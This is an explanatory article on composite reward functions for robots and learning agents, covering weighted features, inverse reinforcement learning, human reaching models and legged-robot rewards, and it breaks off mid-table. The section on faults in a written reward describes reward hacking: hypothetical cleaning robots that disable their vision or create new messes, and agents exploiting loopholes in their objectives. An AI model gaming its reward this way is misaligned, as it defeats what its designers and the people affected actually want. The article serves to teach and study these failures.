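# Composite reward functions: scoring machine behaviour by weighted, measurable features, and what the scores leave out

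## What a composite reward is

A composite reward function scores the behaviour of a robot, a vehicle or a simulated agent by combining several measurements into a single number. Usually, an engineer measures a few features of a run, such as the distance travelled and the energy used, multiplies each by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results. Software then searches for the behaviour with the best total. Engineers score robot arms, walking machines and self-driving cars this way, largely because no instrument can directly measure what they want, such as driving well or walking naturally.

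Driving shows why one measurement is rarely enough. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, judge a drive by progress to the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle and the passenger's experience, as well as effects on others outside the car, including cyclists, pedestrians and the public body that maintains the road. A designer has to express each of these as a quantity and then combine them into one number, because an optimiser can only rank drives that have one score each.

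### From a run to a score

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each step the agent is in some state (its position, its speed, the angles of its joints) and takes an action, such as a motor command. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the record of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. The reward is the number the agent receives for one step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a constant factor, often 0.99, for each step.

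Learning algorithms look for the policy with the highest average return. Control engineers and motion planners usually minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Utility theorists use "utility" for what reinforcement learning researchers call "return". Knox and colleagues treat designing any of these as the same problem.

A feature is a number computed from a trajectory or from a single step. With features f₁ to fₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the composite reward is

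score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Because the weights are the same at every step, weighting the features at each step and adding up the rewards gives the same result as adding up each feature along the trajectory and weighting the totals. The features below are common in robotics. Here p is position, a is the action, Δt is the time between steps, and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.

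| Aim | Typical formula, summed over the steps t | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Short path | Σ ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ | m |
| Smooth motion | Σ ‖jerkₜ‖² Δt | m²/s⁵ |
| Smooth commands | Σ ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖² | square of the command's unit |
| Stability | Σ (rollₜ² + pitchₜ²), the squared tilt of the body | rad² |
| Low energy use | Σ abs(torqueₜ × joint speedₜ) Δt, over all joints | J |

Smaller is better for all five, so they enter a cost with a plus sign and a reward with a minus sign.

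A person has to decide which features to include. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest writing down every objective that comes to mind and asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" then turn out to be ways of saving time, and "drive smoothly" a way of sparing the passenger discomfort. Next, the designer looks for something measurable to represent each underlying aim. For avoiding collisions, they propose peak acceleration or jerk. That choice already involves a judgement, because a hard crash raises both measures but a light scrape against a cyclist would hardly change them.

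The way a feature is measured can greatly change its score. The squares in the table are one example. Ten changes of command of size 1 add up to 10 with or without squaring, but squaring raises the score for a single change of size 10 from 10 to 100. Squaring therefore favours many small corrections over one large one. Jerk is also hard to compute accurately from recorded positions, because the calculation divides by the time step cubed. An error of one millimetre in a single reading produces a false jerk of up to 3 m/s³ if readings are taken every tenth of a second, and up to 3,000 m/s³ if they are taken every hundredth.

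### Weights as exchange rates

Metres and squared jerk have different units, so the designer needs a weight to convert between them before adding them. If a trajectory's penalty is its length plus w times its roughness, w is the number of extra metres the designer would accept to remove one unit of roughness. The value of w depends on the units, so an engineer who switches from metres to centimetres must multiply w by 100 to keep the same ranking. As Shi and Knox note, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every preference between trajectories unchanged. Only the ratios between weights matter, so n weights leave n − 1 real choices.

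People who perform a task well may still be unable to state these rates. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list what a driver trades off on a highway: keeping a safe following distance, staying away from the curb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They wrote that they could both drive competently, but neither believed they could confidently specify a reward for "driving well". In a footnote, they observe that the true reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps simply as "our personal happiness". The difficulty is computing it from the positions and speeds of cars.

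A recent path planner for robots on a grid has a reward of typical size. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *GundamQ*, give their simulated robot, at each step,

Rₜ = w₁η(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + w₂C − w₃β‖aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂‖

where d is the distance to the goal counted along the grid, C is a negative number when the robot hits something, and the last term measures abrupt changes in acceleration, without a square. The first term pays for getting nearer, which is partly reward shaping, meaning extra reward that guides learning without measuring the outcome wanted. The three weights must add up to 1, and the collision weight is 0.3. This looks like a tidy division of importance. However, η and β are free multipliers, and what one unit of abruptness costs in units of progress is w₃β divided by w₁η, a ratio that the designers can set to anything they like while the weights still add up to 1. Shen and colleagues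 name the manual tuning of the reward among the limitations of their system.

### Why designers use sums

An engineer can read a weighted sum and see what a unit of each feature costs. If the motion comes out too jerky, one number goes up and the others stay where they are, and a new concern can join as a new term. (A sum also allows a large enough gain on one feature to pay for any loss on another, which is why some driving scores multiply their parts.)

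There is a mathematical convenience too. Abbeel and Ng add up each feature along a trajectory, with discounting, and average the totals over many runs of the same policy. The result is a short list of numbers, μ₁ to μₙ, which they call the policy's feature expectations. Since the reward is linear in the weights, the policy's expected return is just

w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂ + … + wₙμₙ

Anyone who has measured the policy's μs can score it under new weights with simple arithmetic, but finding the best policy for those weights still takes a new search.

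The form came into machine learning from optimal control, the theory of steering a physical system at the lowest cost. The standard problem there adds a penalty for being away from the target to a penalty for effort. In the notation of Chen's lecture slides on linear systems at the University of Washington, the cost is

J = ½ ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

where x is the deviation from the target, u is the control input, and the matrices Q and R hold the weights. If both matrices are diagonal, the bracket is a weighted sum of squares. The attraction of this cost is that, for a system with linear dynamics and under mild conditions, the best controller has an exact solution: multiply the current state by a fixed matrix, which one equation supplies.

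The designer must choose Q and R, because the mathematics does not determine them. According to Hespanha's textbook on linear systems, the designer selects which outputs to keep small and should treat them as design parameters. As a starting point, the textbook gives Bryson's rule, which sets each weight to one divided by the square of the largest acceptable value of its variable. If the limits are a tilt of 0.1 radian and a torque of 20 newton metres, the weights are 100 and 0.0025, and reaching either limit adds a penalty of exactly 1. Engineers then simulate the system, compare the result with the specification and try other matrices. Making Q ten times larger typically brings the system to its target faster, with larger control inputs.

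In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which cost would make a given controller the best one. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell applied that question to reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which sets out ways to recover a reward from observed behaviour. For tasks with very many states, they considered only rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features. Shi and Knox summarise Ng and Russell's argument that linear rewards are necessary to keep the computation feasible and are generally sufficient, and that anything non-linear can go inside the features. Squared jerk, for example, is non-linear in the motion, but the score still multiplies it by a weight.

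Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walkthrough of the 2000 paper, explains that if the reward is linear in the weights, so is the value of any policy. The search for weights then becomes a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. However, some rewards cannot be expressed with the chosen features. Ng and Russell dealt with this by relaxing their conditions and penalising violations, which keeps the program solvable but does not supply the missing features.

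### Three paths across a room

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a living room, and its planner has found three equally stable paths. Path A is 10 metres long with a roughness of 6. Path B is 12 metres long with a roughness of 2. Path C is 9 metres long with a roughness of 2, and brushes past a person in a chair. The planner scores each path as its length plus w times its roughness, and a lower score is better.

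| Path | Length (m) | Roughness | Cost at w = 0.25 | Cost at w = 0.5 | Cost at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 11.5 | 13 | 16 |
| B | 12 | 2 | 12.5 | 13 | 14 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 9.5 | 10 | 11 |

B is two metres longer than A but has four fewer units of roughness, so the two paths score the same when one unit of roughness counts as much as half a metre (w = 0.5). The robot would take A if w were lower and B if it were higher. Someone who watches a person choose B over A therefore learns only that the person's w is at least 0.5. A large set of rewards can fit the same behaviour, as in this small example, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* treats this as the central difficulty of its subject.

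Path C has the lowest cost in every column, and would at any non-negative weight, because it is shorter than both A and B, smoother than A, and as smooth as B. The designer could make A rank first by setting w below −0.25, but that would reward the robot for jolting. The person in the chair doesn't affect the ranking because neither length nor roughness depends on where the person sits.

### Four faults in a written reward

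The true objective is what the designer and the people affected want, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the formula the software optimises. The room example illustrates four ways the two can differ.

A wrong weight is the easiest fault to fix. Ignoring C, suppose the robot is carrying soup and its owner would accept two extra metres for a gentler ride. The engineer has set w to 0.25, so the robot takes A. The features and measurements are right, and raising w above 0.5 fixes the problem.

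A feature is poorly measured when it tracks something other than the quantity its name suggests. Suppose the engineer computes roughness from the commands sent to the wheels, and path B runs over a raised door sill. The commands stay steady while the soup spills, and raising w makes matters worse by pushing the robot towards the sill. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary cleaning robot whose designer has noticed that, under ordinary circumstances, a cleaner office goes with higher bleach use. Once the designer rewards bleach use, the robot may pour bleach down the drain. The paper connects this with Goodhart's law, the economists' rule that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A measure that passes every test on ordinary behaviour can still fail in this way, because optimising for it can produce behaviour those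 tests didn't cover.

An omitted attribute is something people care about that no feature measures, such as how close path C passes to a person. The designer can correct this by adding a feature that equals 1 when the path passes within half a metre of a person and 0 otherwise, with a weight v in metres. At w = 1, path C then has a total penalty of 11 + v, against 14 for B. C loses once v exceeds 3, which means the designer would send the robot more than three metres out of its way to avoid the person. The arithmetic is simple, but someone must first notice that the existing features leave the person out.

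Amodei and colleagues illustrate the general point with a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the designer rewards only moving the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for knocking it over, but a room holds many such things, including electrical sockets and walls, and listing them all may not be feasible. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment may, they write, "implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Anything left out of the formula has a value of zero in it, so an agent that optimises the formula may cause a major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task. In the living room, C would still have beaten B if it had been only one centimetre shorter instead of three metres shorter.

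Optimising a composite reward can make the things it leaves out worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose proxy reward covers only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could lower a missing attribute slightly and use the freed resources to improve a listed one, which would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

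Their example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The user's total is the sum of the four, and their squares may not add up to more than 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises the proxy, the user's total rises, levels off and then falls. If no attribute can drop below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. The proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which gives a total of about 14. This result depends on the shared limit, because nothing in the model pushes down an unlisted attribute that does not compete with the listed ones. Path C fits the model only loosely, but there too the robot gains its three metres by using up space that the person would have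 liked to keep.

Abbeel and Ng give a more reassuring bound for an agent that learns from an expert's demonstrations. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features plus a remainder those features cannot express, the agent falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest value of that remainder. This bound is useful when the omission is small, but it guarantees very little when the omission is as serious as a person's safety.

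The last of the four faults, a loophole, is a way of scoring well without doing the task. The living-room cost has one, because a robot that never leaves the doorway travels no distance and has no roughness, so its cost is 0, lower than that of any of the three paths. The comparison worked only because all three paths were assumed to arrive. Designers usually close this loophole by rewarding arrival or progress, but that reward can create another. In 1998 researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen described a simulated bicycle that rode in circles near the start when they rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The progress term in Shen and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because a step away from the goal loses exactly as much reward as a step towards it gains.

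Their list of rewards for fixed maps also includes 0.2 for movement, alongside 200 for the goal and −5 for a collision. If every move earns the 0.2, an agent that did not discount future rewards could accumulate reward indefinitely by wandering. With their discount factor of 0.99, wandering forever is worth only 0.2 ÷ 0.01 = 20, a tenth of the reward for the goal. The discount factor removes this loophole here, which a designer who looked only at the list of rewards could miss.

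Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while failing or harming the true objective. Amodei and colleagues use the term only for clever solutions that satisfy the formula but pervert its intent, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and disables its vision, or one that is rewarded for each mess it cleans and makes new ones. They class the broken vase separately, as a negative side effect, though the broader definition also covers it.

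They also trace such cases to general causes, such as goals that the agent can observe only in part, rather than to lapses by individual designers that each have a simple fix. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that sufficiently capable agents often exploit a loophole in their objective, whether engineers wrote it by hand in code or had a system learn it from data.

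## Human reaching movements described as a weighted sum of costs

Researchers who study human movement also write composite costs, but to describe people rather than to instruct machines. Arm reaching is their best-studied case. A hand can travel to a cup of coffee along infinitely many paths, yet *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of the field, points out that people's movements are remarkably similar across attempts and across people. One explanation is that the nervous system picks the movement with the lowest cost. If researchers could write that cost down, "human-like" would have a measurable meaning, and an engineer could give the formula to a robot.

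### The minimum-jerk model

In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed that the hand takes the smoothest possible course to its target. For a movement in a plane that lasts T seconds, their cost is

C = ½ ∫₀ᵀ (x‴² + y‴²) dt

where x and y are the hand's coordinates and the three primes stand for jerk. With only one feature there is no weight to choose. The cost also takes no account of how heavy the arm is or how hard its muscles work.

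For a reach from one point to another, this cost determines the whole movement. The calculus of variations, the mathematics of finding curves that minimise an integral, shows that the sixth derivative of each coordinate must be zero. Each coordinate is therefore a fifth-order polynomial in time, which has six coefficients. Six conditions settle them: the hand's position at the start and at the end, and zero speed and zero acceleration at both moments. Shadmehr and Wise, in their supplementary documents for *Computational Neurobiology of Reaching and Pointing*, give the result, which for a move of distance D from x₀ is

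x(t) = x₀ + D(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), where s = t/T

In a 10-centimetre reach lasting half a second, the hand covers only 1.04 centimetres in the first quarter of the time and 5 centimetres by the halfway point. Its speed is 30(D/T)s²(1 − s)², where D is the distance, T is the duration and s is the fraction of the time elapsed. This gives a symmetrical, bell-shaped curve that peaks in the middle at 37.5 centimetres per second, 1.875 times the average speed.

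Real reaches come close to this. In the pointing experiment in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011), the peak speed was between 1.8 and 2.1 times the average. But the speed curve was lopsided, because people spent 42% of the movement speeding up, while the model predicts 50%. *Interpreting the kinematic theory of rapid human movement* (2026) reports that a cost that also includes time and energy reproduces the lopsidedness, although the simulated hand then sets off unrealistically fast.

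A bigger difficulty is that other costs fit too. One rival model minimises changes in joint torque. Another minimises the scatter in the hand's final position that arises because stronger motor commands are noisier. For reaches between two points in a horizontal plane, both models predict nearly straight paths and bell-shaped speed curves, as minimum jerk does.

### From the movement back to the cost

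Researchers usually test such a model by guessing a cost, computing the movement that minimises it and comparing that movement with what people do. Inverse optimal control, like inverse reinforcement learning, starts from a recorded movement and infers a cost that the movement would minimise.

Berret and colleagues searched for the weights with two nested loops. The inner loop takes a set of weights and computes the movement with the lowest weighted cost, using a physical model of the arm. The outer loop measures how far this movement is from the recorded one, adjusts the weights and starts again. They fixed one weight at 1, since only the ratios matter. Evaluating a single set of weights could take minutes, and the study required solving the inner problem roughly 10,000 times. A search like this can also get stuck at weights that no small change improves, even if a quite different set would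 fit better, so they restarted it from random weights and found that the answers were fairly stable.

### Pointing at a bar

The researchers also needed a task for which the candidate costs predict different movements. They replaced the target point with a vertical bar 2.5 metres tall, so that each person had to choose a height as well as a path. Twenty seated participants looked at the bar, closed their eyes and quickly touched it with a fingertip. They could move the shoulder and elbow, while light sticks held the wrist still. Each person made 20 movements from each of five starting postures, giving 2,000 in all. Although participants could touch any point on the bar, most kept returning to the same regions of it.

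The researchers took eight candidate costs from earlier work. The table shows how each performed on its own. The two joint-smoothness costs share a row because their predictions were so similar.

| Cost | What it penalises | How its predictions compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Joint smoothness (two costs) | Acceleration or jerk of the joint angles | Best on where people touched the bar (about 5 cm off); wrong curvature from two postures |
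| Energy | Mechanical work done by the joints, whether positive or negative | About 11 cm off; from the same two postures, paths too arched |
| Geodesic | Length of the path through joint angles, measured by kinetic energy | Moderate overall, good on curvature |
| Hand jerk | Jerk of the hand | Moderate; paths too straight |
| Torque change | Changes in joint torque | Poor, often in the wrong direction |
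| Effort | The motor commands to the muscles | Poor, up to 23 cm off |
| Torque | Size of the joint torques | Worst, with unrealistic paths |

When the search could combine all eight costs, energy made up about 40% of the total cost on average and joint smoothness about 35%. For 15 of the 20 participants, the mix was essentially these two. The predicted paths were off by 1.7 to 6.5 centimetres, depending on the person. Two participants had moved erratically, touching points all over the bar, and energy had zero weight in the mix for both.

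These percentages are shares of the total cost, which can differ considerably from the weights. The weights on energy and joint acceleration were in a ratio of roughly 10 to 1, even though the two contributed similar amounts to the total. For the most typical participant, the geodesic cost had a noticeable weight but contributed less than 1% of the total. Reading weights as priorities can therefore be badly misleading unless the features have comparable sizes.

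Berret and colleagues then modelled every participant with the same mix of energy and joint acceleration, weighted 10 to 1. It matched the finger paths better than any single cost. From two of the postures, people's paths were straight or arched slightly upwards. Joint smoothness alone predicted paths that sagged, energy alone predicted too much arch, and the mix predicted roughly the right shape. The mix was less accurate about where the finger touched, missing by about 8 centimetres compared with 5 for joint smoothness alone. The comparison also favoured the mix, because its ratio came from the same movements it then had to predict.

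The researchers acknowledge a more general worry that a theory in which the brain can combine any costs in any proportions could explain almost every result and might be impossible to refute. They reply that energy and smoothness have a plausible biological purpose, because saving energy delays fatigue and moving smoothly protects muscles and joints from injury. This is a reason to take the two costs seriously, but the experiment did not test it.

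### Later tests

The case for including energy has since weakened. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* (2016) compared a composite cost with its three component costs. Movements predicted by the composite deviated from the recorded ones by 5.5 centimetres on average, and those predicted by the smoothness-type cost alone by 6.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. The error for energy alone was 15.5 centimetres.

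Other researchers have gone back to the bar experiment and let the weights change during the movement. *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study of two of the participants, reduced the average joint-angle error from 10.4° with one fixed set of weights to 5.6° with eight successive sets. The full study, *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), covers 15 participants and seven candidate costs. Joint acceleration dominated, especially at the start and end of the reach, while torque change played a smaller part in the middle and energy mattered little.

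With weights fitted to each person and posture, the average error was 9.6°, against 15.4° for the fixed weights of 2011. Mehrdad and colleagues also fitted a single schedule of weights for everyone and every posture, which they report cut the error by 27%. However, their averages for the five postures work out at 12.5°, against 15.7° for the old weights, a cut of 20%. The new method is also far more flexible, since it can set seven new weights for every two time steps. Still, it is impressive that one schedule worked for 15 people.

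The 2026 team argues that the 2011 weights fit so poorly that many other mixtures would do equally badly, so the energy explanation may "simply not be identifiable". The same doubt applies to their own shared schedule, because from one posture it is still 18° off. The teams may also disagree partly because they measured fit differently. Berret and colleagues compared hand paths and left out speeds, which are noisier, whereas the 2026 team compared joint angles and joint speeds. Nobody has yet found one cost that covers a wide range of movements, a problem that *Embodied sensorimotor control* lists among the field's challenges.

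### Why a good fit does not show what people value

Even an excellent fit would not establish why people move as they do. Wong, Cluff and colleagues (2021), in *The energetic basis for smooth human arm movements*, measured the oxygen consumption of ten people who swung both arms back and forth at different rates. The participants made smaller swings at faster rates, which kept the mechanical work per second constant. Their energy use still rose from 5.3 watts at the slowest rate to 19 watts at the fastest. The researchers attribute the increase to the energy needed to switch muscle force on and off quickly, which would make jerky movements use more energy than smooth ones.

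Wong and colleagues then used their energy measurements to compute the reach that would use the least energy to cover 30 centimetres in 0.65 seconds. It had the familiar bell-shaped speed curve, with a correlation of 0.99 with human data. Minimising torque change gave a correlation of 0.98. A person who reaches smoothly may therefore be saving energy, avoiding error or doing both, and Wong and colleagues say that their study cannot separate the two. Here the features are uncertain as well as their weights, whereas in the living-room example only the weight was uncertain.

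This matters little for a robot that only has to copy the reach, but a great deal for one that faces a new situation. Costs that predict the same movement in one task can predict different movements in another, as they did when the target became a bar. People also seem to change the weights. Berret and colleagues cite evidence that tired people trade accuracy against effort differently, and they expect someone jumping as high as possible to care less about saving energy.

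Inferring preferences from behaviour also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to actions, called a behavioural model. The 2011 study assumed that people's average movements were optimal, while the 2026 study assumed that a movement becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues that any such model will be at least somewhat wrong, since building a complete one would require answering many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

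Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to a very wrong reward. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. For a broad class of models, including the standard ones with random error, some pairs of rewards are almost 1 apart and still produce nearly identical behaviour. For example, someone with a very faint preference acts almost at random, and so does someone with the opposite faint preference, so a tiny error in the observed behaviour can make one look like the other.

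Their result on discounting is more surprising. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 when the person's is really 0.98, there is no guarantee that the inferred reward is within 0.5 of the true one. The proof uses a kind of reward shaping that adds reward when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. With the right discount factor, these amounts cancel out along a trajectory and do not affect behaviour, so the observer cannot infer their size from behaviour. With the wrong one, a hundredth of each amount is left over. Since the amounts can be of any size, the remainder can outweigh everything else in the reward. The same holds if the observer is slightly wrong about how actions change the world.

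These are worst-case results, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to break the guarantee. The proofs also assume an agent with a finite number of states and actions, so they do not carry over directly to an arm. Some mistakes are harmless, such as misjudging how random a person's choices are. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), an earlier analysis, used a simpler test of whether two rewards match. It found that one standard model of noisy choice is robust to at least moderate errors, while the assumption of perfect optimality is highly sensitive to them. Narrowing down the possible rewards in advance may also help, provided the true one is still among them. A list of eight candidate costs does this narrowing, but none of the eight can express the aim of moving slowly so as not to startle a child.

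### A robot that guides a walker

Moon and Seo (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Training of Robotic Guide Using Human Path Prediction Network*, put a smoothness term into the reward of a machine that leads people. Their wheeled robot is meant for people with visual impairments, who hold a handle on it and feel which way it is going. Its reward for a complete walk is

−1 × completion time − 100 × path error + 30 × smoothness of the walker's path

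Path error is the Fréchet distance, often pictured as the length of the shortest leash that would let a dog follow one path while its owner follows the other. Smoothness is the spectral arc length, a negative number calculated from the frequencies in the walker's speed. It gets closer to zero as the walk gets smoother. At these weights, one unit of smoothness is worth 30 units of time or 0.3 units of path error. Moon and Seo set the weights themselves instead of learning them from walkers' comparisons of different walks.

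Because training the robot directly on people would have been slow and possibly dangerous, the researchers recorded 1,507 walks with 11 blindfolded, sighted volunteers and trained a neural network to predict how a walker responds to the robot. The robot then practised on more than 80,000 simulated walks. Eight new volunteers, also sighted and blindfolded, walked significantly more smoothly with this robot than with one trained on time and path error alone, and path error did not differ significantly.

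The robot achieved this partly by starting to slow down 3 to 3.5 seconds before it stopped, compared with 2 to 2.5 seconds for the other version. It also avoided sharp turns. On one walk it went straight on instead of taking the last turn of the route, though Moon and Seo say such obvious departures were rare.

The smoothness term captures part of comfort, since sudden stops and sharp turns are unpleasant for someone who cannot see them coming. However, a walker can move smoothly and still feel anxious, find the pace wrong, have a tired arm or not know where the robot is heading. The test could not detect any of this because its only measure of comfort was the smoothness score that the robot had trained on. People tend to reach smoothly when they choose their own movements, but this is weak evidence about how they feel when a machine chooses for them. Safety also depends on the surroundings.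 Skipping a turn in an open room only takes the walker off the route, but skipping one on a pavement might lead the walker into the road. The reward would count both only as distance from the route.

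## Walking robots: a dozen terms for a natural gait

Rewards for legged robots usually have many more terms than the guide robot's three. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses 14 terms for a four-legged robot and 16 for a humanoid. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that rewards for humanoids often have more than 20. Only a few of these terms describe where the robot should go. Most of the others discourage movements that would damage the machine, drain its battery or look wrong.

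### One reward, line by line

In *AnyBody*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) train the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints, to follow targets for chosen points on its body. For example, an operator can set a path for the torso and let the robot work out its steps. The controller sends each joint a new command 50 times a second. The reward has twelve terms, which the researchers combine differently for three tasks: walking with the torso on a moving target, writing words in the air with the right wrist, and reaching past obstacles.

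| Term | What it measures | Walking | Writing | Reaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance of the torso or wrist from its target | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Position, long range | The same distance on a wider scale | – | – | 4 |
| Velocity | Difference from the target's velocity | 3 | 6 | – |
| Overall position | Drift away from the planned path | 1 | – | – |
| Overall orientation | Error in the direction the body faces | 1 | – | – |
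| Upright posture | Tilt of the body | – | −1 | – |
| Obstacles | Entry into the space around an obstacle | – | – | −10 |
| Unwanted contact | Force above 1 newton on any part except feet and wrists | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Action rate | Change from one command to the next | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Joint limits | Movement beyond a joint's permitted range | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Joint acceleration | Acceleration of the joints | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
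| Joint torque | Turning force of the motors | −10⁻⁵ | −10⁻⁵ | −10⁻⁵ |

The first three terms describe the task. The next four keep the robot stable, on course and clear of obstacles. These four can conflict with the task. For example, large letters require the robot to lean, which the upright term penalises. That term has a weight of 1, against 12 for the wrist's position, so leaning can still be worthwhile. The last five terms limit rough or damaging movement and are the same for all three tasks.

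None of the reward's twelve terms measures whether the robot moves naturally. The natural movement comes mainly from an earlier stage, in which Li and colleagues trained a network on about 140 hours of recorded human movement. They then froze the part of the network that turns a compact code for a movement into joint commands, and used the reward only to adjust the codes.

### Exponentials and squares

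The terms with positive weights all have the same shape. If e is the error and σ is a distance or speed chosen by the designer, the term pays

w × exp(−e²/σ²)

This equals w when the error is zero and approaches zero as the error grows. For walking, w is 3 and σ is 0.3 metres, so the robot receives 3 per step when its torso is on target, 1.1 when it is 30 centimetres off, 0.05 at 60 centimetres and almost nothing at a metre.

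Far from the target the curve is almost flat, so a small improvement barely raises the reward and gives the learning algorithm little guidance. This is why reaching has a second position term. If the wrist is a metre from its target and moves 10 centimetres closer, the main term (weight 12, σ = 0.4) rises by only 0.05, while the long-range term (weight 4, σ = 0.8) rises by 0.29.

Most of the penalties grow with the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the penalty. These penalties have no upper limit, and they discourage the worst behaviour most strongly. The positive terms for walking add up to at most 8 per step, but a single violent movement can incur a penalty larger than 8.

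This creates a risk early in training, when the robot falls constantly and moves badly. If the penalties for an average step exceed its rewards, a robot that ends the attempt by falling gets a better return than one that keeps trying. Many designers therefore add a bonus for every step the robot stays up, and begin with weak penalties. *Hold My Beer* (2025) multiplies all negative terms by a factor that starts at 0.5. The factor shrinks slightly while attempts last less than 0.4 seconds, and grows, up to a maximum of 1, once they last more than 2.1 seconds. With such a schedule, the published penalty weights apply in full only at the end of training.

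Some designers use exponentials for smoothness too. *Creating a Dynamic Quadrupedal Robotic Goalkeeper with Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives weights of 0.5 to following a path with the feet, 0.3 to imitating an animated movement and 0.2 to smoothness. Since each exponential lies between 0 and 1, each weight is roughly the most its part can contribute. Once a dive is violent enough to bring the smoothness part close to zero, though, making it more violent barely lowers the score.

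### Small weights on large numbers

The joint acceleration penalty in *AnyBody* can be significant even though its weight, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, is 40 million times smaller than the weight on joint limits. A joint can easily accelerate at 100 radians per second squared. The penalty is the weight times the square of that, 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 10,000, or 0.0025. If the command to the same joint changes by 0.05, the action-rate penalty is 0.1 × 0.05², or 0.00025. The acceleration penalty is ten times larger in this example, although its weight is 400,000 times smaller.

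The penalty also adds up over the joints, as the formula in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. If all 29 joints accelerate at 100 radians per second squared, the penalty is 0.07. At 1,000, a change in speed of 5 radians per second within one 5-millisecond simulator step, it is 7.25. That would cancel nearly all the reward the robot can get for walking in that step.

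Under Bryson's rule, a weight of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ corresponds to a largest acceptable acceleration of 2,000 radians per second squared, at which one joint alone would reduce the score by one point.

Comparing weights between papers is just as misleading. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot, lists a weight of 0.0002 for joint acceleration, 800 times the weight in *AnyBody*. But *AnyBody* squares the acceleration, while the table in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* shows it without a square. For one joint at 100 radians per second squared, the penalty in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* is therefore 0.02, only eight times the penalty in *AnyBody*. Above 800 radians per second squared, *AnyBody* gives the larger penalty.

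### Taking smoothness out of the reward

In *Athena-WBC* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues at the robot maker XPENG tested what the smoothness penalties do. They trained a simulated 80-kilogram humanoid to reproduce recorded human movements. Their standard controller failed on some recordings even when trained on nothing else, and they suspected that the penalties were ruling out the fast movements it needed.

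Jiang and colleagues divided the penalties into two kinds. Limits on joint position, joint speed, torque and foot slip keep the robot within what is physically possible and safe. Penalties on torque size, joint speed and acceleration, and changes in commands and torques reflect a preference for gentle control. They kept only the limits. In two further versions, they put smoothness into the training loss, the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises when it adjusts the network.

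| Where smoothness enters | Success, ordinary movements | Success, hard movements | Action rate | Action jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 98.18% | 91.81% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Nowhere | 99.46% | 95.33% | 1.46 | 2.01 |
| Loss, CAPS method | 98.75% | 93.30% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Loss, Grad-CAPS method | 98.95% | 93.39% | 0.56 | 0.51 |

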